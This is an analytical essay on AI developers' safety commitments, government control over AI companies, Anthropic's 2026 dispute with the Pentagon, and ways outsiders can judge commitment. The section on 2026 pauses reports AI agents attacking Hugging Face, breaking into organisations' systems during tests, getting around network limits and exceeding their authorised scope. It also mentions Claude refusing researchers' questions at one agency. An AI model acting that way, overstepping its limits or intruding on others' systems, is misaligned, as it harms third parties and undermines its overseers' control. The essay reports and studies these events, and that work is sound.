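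Honesty about a promise's limits is useful, but the timing counts against Anthropic. It wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen", and it had met its existing safety standard at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic gave up the pledge when keeping it looked likely to become harder, which is when keeping it would have shown commitment.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

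OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

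Google DeepMind stated its condition more broadly in its Frontier Safety Framework that year. It said that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to check because it requires a rival's release and a public announcement. However, OpenAI judges whether the other conditions hold.

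If each developer keeps strong safeguards only if it trusts its rivals to do the same, the outcome can be stable with all of them keeping strong safeguards or with all of them keeping weak ones. In the example with a threshold of 0.6, developers who start with 70% trust in each other stay careful, and those who start with 50% rush, even though their payoffs are identical.

### Developers that slowed down in 2026

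OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without an agreement with rivals, so competition doesn't make it impossible for a developer to slow down alone.

| Delay | What came before it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, with its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training | Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests | Several weeks for the training |
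| OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around network limits on 20 September | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No October release, as OpenAI had planned |

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the pauses themselves, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the shelved release. The Associated Press described the background to OpenAI's September pause differently, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

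All three pauses followed incidents. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. A company in this position has selfish reasons to pause, since another attack could bring lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers.

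The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public could use the model. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the earlier incidents. None of the four cases involved a model that worked well for customers and endangered only people who weren't customers.

The costs are hard to estimate, because a pause in training mostly postpones revenue from future models. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than its two-week pause did, because the company gave up a planned launch. But it still had a new model to sell, since it had introduced GPT-6 Astra only in September. These delays show that a leading developer can afford to stop for a few weeks, but they don't show that it could afford to stop for a year, particularly if its bills are as large as Anthropic's.

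### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei argued for a more general slowdown in September, two months after the employees' letter on pacing. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed that laboratories host outside evaluators, companies coordinate and countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators without waiting for others, and promised them permanent, employee-level access.

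Sam Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Altman's quick response is what Askell and colleagues would hope for, since one developer's visible step gave another a reason to follow. But it was a fairly easy step to take. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Evaluators with an office and a pass do not slow training unless someone inside the laboratory acts on their findings.

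Coordinating the pace of AI development would require much greater sacrifices, and Amodei did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. He wrote that democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far their companies can slow down, and he considered the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. After Anthropic's listing in November, he went further and promised to take as long as necessary over safety.

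### Must a careful developer stay at the frontier?

Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally assumes that a careful developer does more good at the front of the industry than behind it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. California, New York and the European Union later drew on these policies when writing rules for developers. Some safety research also needs the most capable models, because weaker ones may not show the behavior researchers want to study.

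But Anthropic credits the original idea for its policy to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and does not compete to build them. METR still needed a leading developer to put the idea into practice, and rivals might have ignored a company two years behind them. This suggests that a developer needs to be near the front to have influence, but it doesn't show how near. A developer six months behind might keep most of its influence, and one that trained leading models but released them late could still do its research.

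A careful developer also adds to the competition it worries about. In the race model, with μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%. To avoid raising the overall risk, a careful newcomer has to offset this increase by improving its rivals' conduct or by winning in place of a more careless team. How it uses its influence also matters. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for regulation, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

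A company could use the same argument to defend almost any conduct, such as an early release, a deal with an investor it distrusts or a broken promise, because each helps it stay ahead. Every developer can also believe that its rivals are less careful than it is. They cannot all be right, but they will all rush if each acts on that belief.

The example of the two teams suggests that the more able team makes the world safer by cutting its precautions only while it remains safer than the rival it displaces. Once the two teams are equally safe, it no longer matters to outsiders which one wins. A developer that relies on this argument could say in advance how it will measure its safety advantage and what it will do if that advantage disappears.

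OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and to help it instead, goes some way towards this, because OpenAI would have to give up its own place at the frontier. By contrast, Anthropic's duty to delay applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

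## State control

State control, meaning a government's power over a developer's decisions, can push a company towards an impartial goal or away from one. Only governments can make a rule that binds every developer, and such a rule would remove much of the reason to race. But governments also want things from AI for themselves, such as better weapons and intelligence gathering, and they can press developers to supply them.

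### Seven ways to direct a company

| Channel | What the state can make a developer do |
|---|---|
| Ownership of most votes | Almost anything lawful, because the state chooses the board |
| Special share with veto rights | Drop plans that the share covers, such as a foreign sale |
| Appointments | Share information and hear the state's view; obey, if appointees are a majority |
| Licensing | Meet conditions before it trains a model, sells it or imports chips |
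| Procurement | Accept contract terms, if it wants the sale |
| Threats | Accept terms to avoid a larger loss elsewhere |
| Informal direction | Do what it thinks officials want, without any order |

A government can own a large stake in a company without having much control over it. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, for $8.9 billion, but it received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. In June 2025 it had acquired a single "golden share" in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. That share lets the president block plant closures, moving the headquarters and several other decisions. A similar share in an AI developer might let the president stop a sale to foreigners. It would not let him order more safety tests, but he could offer to approve the sale if the developer agreed to run them.

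Licensing can apply to every developer in a country at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how companies might first have to notify the government of very large training runs and later get a regulator's approval. A company that refused could not buy the advanced chips it needed. In the delay inequality, such a rule raises k, at least among domestic rivals. The United States has so far relied on voluntary testing, which the National Security Agency runs under a June 2026 executive order (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

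Informal direction is the hardest channel of state control for outsiders to detect, because a company can act on its guess about what officials want without ever receiving an order. Staff who move between government and industry can help a company guess. Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Her experience may equally help OpenAI argue for limits.

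### Whose interests a government counts

A state that owns a developer can tell it to ignore profit, and a democratic government answers to far more people than a company with shareholders does. But a state's duties are to its own citizens, or in an autocracy to its rulers, and most of the people AI affects live in other countries.

Suppose delaying a model's release would bring $10 billion in benefits, spread evenly over everyone in the world, and would cost the developer's home country $2 billion. An impartial decision-maker would delay. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so a government that considered only its own people would count $0.4 billion of the benefit in the United States or $1.7 billion in China. Either government would release the model, because its share of the benefit is less than the $2 billion cost. If the whole benefit fell at home,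 either government would delay, but an owner who cared only about profit would still release the model.

State control helps most with dangers that threaten the state's own people, such as an attack on their power grid. It helps less with dangers abroad. It can also create dangers that a profit-seeking owner would not, since a company has little commercial reason to monitor a foreign population or a government's critics unless a government pays it to.

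Governments are not clearly better on long-term goals either. They last longer than most companies and sometimes plan for centuries, as when they bury nuclear waste, but people not yet born cannot vote.

### Evidence from utilities and nuclear plants

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) found that publicly owned utilities broke environmental law more often than private ones. They used official American records on more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, some public and some private, and adjusted for other differences between them. Their finding counts against the idea that freedom from profit makes organisations more careful of others.

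| Measure | Publicly owned compared with privately owned |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| The same, high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities' monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | 20% less likely |

These are relative differences. If 100 of every 1,000 private plants broke a rule, about 109 public ones would.

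Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to how governments treat each other. A city that runs a water utility has to raise prices or taxes to pay for repairs, and voters dislike both. The city can also lobby the regulator through political channels. A fine takes money from taxpayers rather than from owners who could have prevented the violation, so regulators have less reason to impose one.

Most public owners in the study were local bodies supervised by a separate state or federal agency. A national AI project would face a weaker check if the same government both ran and regulated it. But a town may neglect its pipes for lack of money, which would be less of a problem for a project that a president considered vital. The study also covers routine pollution inside the owners' own country, so it doesn't show how public owners treat foreigners.

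Nuclear power offers evidence on how a stronger profit motive affects safety. Between 1999 and 2007, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that stayed with their utilities. It measured safety by unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

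The new owners had a commercial reason to be careful, because an independent company earned nothing while its reactor stood idle. A utility with regulated prices could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that the sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity for their capacity, so running a plant well apparently served both profit and safety.

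Most of the sellers were investor-owned companies, so Hausman's study mainly compares two kinds of private owner and doesn't show that private owners are safer than the state. The federal regulator also keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down. AI developers have no comparable supervisor, and a model that endangers strangers may keep earning money. No reactor in the study melted down, so Hausman had to use small incidents as a proxy for disaster, as a study of AI would.

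Both studies suggest that a strong, independent regulator may matter more than who owns the plant. Neither study examined a state that wanted the product for its own use, as the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) did with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a good working relationship. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

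In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

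The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

Only part of Anthropic's position was impartial. The ban on autonomous warfare would mainly protect people in other countries, but the surveillance ban protected Americans. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed analysis and some collection of foreign intelligence. The surveillance ban that Anthropic defended at great expense was therefore narrower than its general policy, which also covers mass surveillance abroad.

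### From ultimatum to blacklist

Pete Hegseth, the secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, though this would mean treating Claude as indispensable rather than dangerous.

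Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on them. About an hour later Hegseth, also on social media, announced the supply-chain label and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours.

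The written justification, a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, is dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March the under secretary wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

The sanctions went far beyond the government declining to buy from Anthropic. Losing the whole 2025 agreement would have cost the company at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times that amount. In the delay inequality, losing government purchases alone modestly raises C, the cost of acting on a goal, but a boycott that includes other customers can raise it enormously.

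### Two courts and two laws

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, only one earlier use of these powers has been publicly reported.

In court, the government interpreted the ban more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*”, its lawyers said the label would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department. A contractor who had read only Hegseth's post could easily have stopped using Claude altogether, which suggests that a threat can lead companies to do much more than the law requires.

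| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
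| Steps the department skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Result | Permanent ban on enforcing these measures | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and said the department was still free to choose another supplier.

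The Washington judges split two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law she applied and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But they held that the broader law depends on what a supplier does. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse one during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law, like the one Lin applied, required malice.

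The two courts also interpreted similar evidence differently. As Steptoe recounts, the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

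The majority's reasoning is a greater threat to a careful developer than Hegseth's original claim of sabotage. Any developer that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests has built in a restriction that the military might later dislike, and under this ruling its motives will not protect it. The department is right that a commander needs to know whether a system will work, but it tests each model before using it, and Lin saw no explanation of why those tests were not enough.

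On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic argued the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the petition was still undecided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to accept it.

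For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but other agencies and private customers can use it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, thinks Anthropic wanted the benefits of being a military supplier along with a "private veto over lawful operations". He argues that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Anthropic had also suggested that the department could ask it for exceptions to its two limits. Officials took this to mean calling the company for permission in real time.

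But a supplier that declines a sale has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Thayer's argument is also about accountability to Americans, but the foreigners whom an unreliable weapon might kill cannot vote for either the president or Anthropic's board.

Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If those clauses bind the Pentagon as firmly as Anthropic's would have, the government punished one company for limits it accepted from another. If they are weaker, Anthropic's refusal achieved less than it seems to have, because the Pentagon got what it wanted from a rival. Amodei thought they were weaker and told his staff at the time that OpenAI's safeguards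 were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

### The White House accord

The government took a friendlier approach to the whole industry on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

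The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. An auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it, but the accord gives no one the legal power to stop its release.

Other laws may make the promises slightly more enforceable. A company that falsely tells customers or investors that it has working controls could face a deception case. The government can also pressure signatories informally, and after February none of them could assume that a quarrel with the White House would do them little harm. But officials can use that pressure for whatever they want, including a faster release or fewer restrictions on military use.

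Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, whose job is to protect one country, the United States.

### What is known about China's influence

China's government has formal power over every AI company that serves the Chinese public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Its output must uphold "core socialist values". Chinese companies must also allow Communist Party branches to operate inside them, and a 2017 law requires them to assist intelligence work.

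The state has bought special shares in some private technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A similar investor later bought 1% of a unit of Alibaba. Both companies develop AI, but these stakes concerned their control of media and online content.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his associates own the company, so the state has to influence it by means other than ownership. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

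| Claim about DeepSeek | Basis |
|---|---|
| It must follow the rules on registration and content | Published law |
| It stores users' data in China, where the intelligence law applies | Its own privacy policy |
| Liang met the premier in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February | State media |
| Some of its staff could not travel abroad freely | Press reports from unnamed sources |
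| Officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips, which delayed a model | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| It willingly helps China's military and intelligence services | An unnamed US official, without published proof |
| The state chose its policy of releasing models openly | Conjecture |

In September 2025 a US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre may be biased because it belongs to a rival government, but anyone can see the effect of China's content rules by asking the models about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

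If the report about Huawei is true, the Chinese state slowed down a leading developer to make China less dependent on American chips. That is a national aim, and any benefit to the rest of the world was accidental.

The American and Chinese governments used some of the same methods. In 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and days later the authorities halted the record stock-market listing of Ant, his payments company. The clearest difference is in how a company can respond. Ant gave in and restructured, while Anthropic sued and within weeks won a temporary court order that restored most of its government business.

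### Gulf investors

MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic.

These funds have little formal power over the developers, because the OpenAI Foundation, Elon Musk, and Anthropic's founders and trust choose the directors. A Gulf fund that owns a few per cent of any of these companies mainly has a claim on profits.

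Amodei worried about a less formal kind of influence. In a July 2025 memo that WIRED published, he told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial role, but admitted that the hope of more money in later rounds could give them "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors a year earlier, when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its shares in the company.

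A state that hosts a developer's computers has more control over the developer than one that owns a few of its shares. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, built by the local company G42. The Emirati government could cut off the centre's electricity or change the law that covers it. The US government also has some control, because the chips need American export licences. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping enough capacity elsewhere, but this becomes harder as it needs more electricity.

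### Proposals for public or international control

Since a state mainly serves its own people, several proposals try to widen the group whose interests count.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Whose interests would count |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Its citizens, or its rulers |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Citizens of the member countries |
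| International agency | Member states | In principle everyone, as their governments represent them |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, directors and the host government | Investors anywhere, in proportion to their money, and the host's citizens |

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters expect better security and an end to racing between American companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see such a project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. A national project would also concentrate power. In the Anthropic dispute, a company and a court could each say no to the president, but the director of a government laboratory could be fired for doing so.

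Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies, which would carry out the largest training runs at secure sites. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single states. More countries would have a say, and each would have some power to object. The obvious difficulty is that the partnership would not include China.

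The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much harm this could do. With μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, five teams with moderate enmity (e = 0.5) face a 60% chance of disaster. If they merged into two blocs that each considered the other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the chance would fall only to 50%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 after the merger, the chance would fall to zero. The safety benefit of a partnership therefore depends heavily on whether it frightens those it leaves out. Belfield includes agreements with adversaries among the partnership's later steps.

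He also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would check countries' safeguards and spread the benefits of AI, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the best chips. This is the only one of his proposals that could formally include everyone. But governments, including unelected ones, would still speak for their people, and the few states that make the chips would have far more influence than the rest.

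Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and the companies he hopes to bring under control may reach their goals before then. He also assumes that leading models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, and accepts that his case weakens if better algorithms or scattered training make so many chips unnecessary.

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model built on existing institutions. Companies would continue to develop AI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares. Bostrom considers the model imperfect but easier to set up quickly than the alternatives, because it needs little public money and current owners have no reason to resist it.

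Critics object that it would reward founders and early investors whom they blame for making AI more dangerous. Bostrom answers that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, and that society should be slow to take property from people who followed the rules of the time. Buying newly issued shares would also give developers more money for the AI race. Investors could mostly avoid this by buying only existing shares, though strong demand for them would still make it easier for a company to raise capital later.

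A harder objection is that people with no savings would own no shares. Their governments or pension funds could buy some for them, but a poor country can afford few, and its rulers might keep the proceeds. Shares in today's leading developers also carry little or no control. A farmer in Kenya whose pension fund owned part of Anthropic would gain if the company prospered, but the fund's votes could not stop a release that endangered him.

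Bostrom sees an advantage in having a company develop AI rather than a national project, because both the company and the host government would have to approve a dangerous step. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this double veto on a small scale. Anthropic refused two uses of its model, and the government turned to the company's competitors. Where a government can choose among several developers, one company's veto protects outsiders only if the others also refuse.

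## How outsiders judge a developer's commitment

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 knowing that the government had threatened to blacklist it. The refusal is therefore better evidence of commitment than the company's mission statement, which carried no such risk. Most other evidence falls between the two in strength. The table lists the kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

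| Evidence | What it can show | How an uncommitted developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | What the developer wants people to believe | Say whatever is popular |
| Written policies | Which dangers it has considered and who decides | Use vague wording and leave exceptions |
| Resources spent | What it puts first when money and chips are scarce | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
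| Promises kept | That it keeps its word | Promise only what it would have done anyway |
| Costly acts | What it is ready to lose | Present a forced or profitable step as a sacrifice |
| Private records made public | What its leaders thought when they expected no audience | Keep sensitive discussions out of writing |

### How much an act should change an outsider's mind

A costly signal is an act that an uncommitted organisation would find harder to perform than a committed one. The economist Michael Spence explained the idea in 1973 with the example of job applicants. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree can show ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

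A high price is not enough to make an act a costly signal. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to future purchases, mostly of computing power, but a company that cared only about growth might have signed the same contracts.

Bayes' rule shows how far an act should change someone's belief. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider thinks a developer has a 50% chance of being committed. She expects that 60% of committed developers and 30% of uncommitted ones would delay a profitable model in its position. If the developer delays, the chance that it is committed becomes

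(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.3 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 67%

If there were 100 committed and 100 uncommitted developers, 90 would delay, and 60 of those 90 would be committed. Publishing a safety policy barely changes an outsider's belief that a developer is committed if 90% of committed and 85% of uncommitted developers would do it, because 90 of the 175 developers with a policy (51%) would be committed.

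| What the outsider sees | Committed developers that would do this | Uncommitted developers that would do this | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| No delay | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| A published policy | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| No published policy | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| A pause after a public accident | 90% | 80% | 53% |

Only the ratio between the two percentages matters. About 12 policies, each providing independent evidence, would change her belief as much as one delay. She also learns more from a missing policy than from a published one, since nearly every developer publishes one. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 all followed incidents, so they most resemble the last row.

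A reputation for being careful can attract customers and recruits, and the larger these rewards are, the less any one careful act shows about a developer's commitment. In the first example of the delay inequality, a decision-maker with λ = 0.1 valued the good done by a delay at $0.5 billion and faced a personal cost of $0.3 billion, so he would delay. Someone with λ = 0.01 would value the same good at only $0.05 billion and release the model. But if a careful image were worth another $0.4 billion to him, he would delay too, and outsiders could no longer tell the two apart.

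### Public statements and lobbying

Outsiders can compare what a company tells the public with what it asks lawmakers to do. The table draws on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

| Developer | What its leaders have said | What the company or its allies have done |
|---|---|---|
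| OpenAI | Sam Altman urged senators to license AI developers in 2023 | Lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act in 2023; opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024; endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis wants the world to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | Opposed SB 1047; a trade association that includes Google opposed SB 315 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei has called for a slower pace | Raised concerns about SB 1047, then gave it cautious support; endorsed California's SB 53 and SB 315 |
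| Meta | Its leaders played down extreme risks until a change of leadership in 2025 | Lobbied against SB 1047; a trade association that includes Meta opposed SB 315 |
| xAI | Elon Musk says that AI could kill everyone | Musk supported SB 1047, but the company says little about policy |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take safety precautions, but California's governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, mainly requires them to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. SB 315 adds independent audits.

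A company can oppose a bill because it is badly written, so opposition to SB 1047 is, on its own, weak evidence that a company lacks commitment. Altman's reversal on licensing is stronger evidence. He called for licences in 2023, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

Outsiders can also learn something from political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded Leading the Future, a group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against rules such as mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 averaged more than that every three hours, although the company was much smaller when it made the donation in February.

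Developers can also support regulation out of self-interest. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argues that large companies exaggerate extreme risks to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic had already published a safety policy when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required less new work from it than from some rivals. A company's support for a law is stronger evidence of commitment when the law would burden it more than its competitors.

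Consistency between a developer's public statements and its lobbying isn't evidence of commitment either. Mensch publicly dismisses the idea of extreme risk, so Mistral would be consistent if it lobbied against every safety law.

### What written policies commit companies to

When a company's policy states exactly what the company will do, outsiders can later check whether it did. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how exact these policies are. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

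Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better using existing practices.

Many of the low scores reflect wording that leaves decisions open. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", without saying who would decide. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises only to avoid "severe" risk without defining "severe", outsiders can't show that it has broken the promise.

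Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment appears in a company's policy, not whether the company keeps it. Their score mainly reflects how many commitments outsiders could hold the company to. A careful company could score badly because its policy is short, and a careless company could raise its score with a better-written policy.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a stricter test for claims about who can stop a model. A company would have to name the person responsible, give the date the arrangement began and publish a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. It would also have to show that someone had used the power to stop a model, or had tested it with independent observers. The researchers prefer an admission that a company has never stopped anything to a description of its process.

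Some policies are now legally enforceable. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, and vague wording makes violations hard to prove.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

Policies are one part of the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers 37 indicators in six areas. For the 2026 edition, the institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

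| Developer | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI dropped a grade because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary. In 2026 the institute also added indicators on military use and safety incidents, which account for part of any change. The evidence predates OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face.

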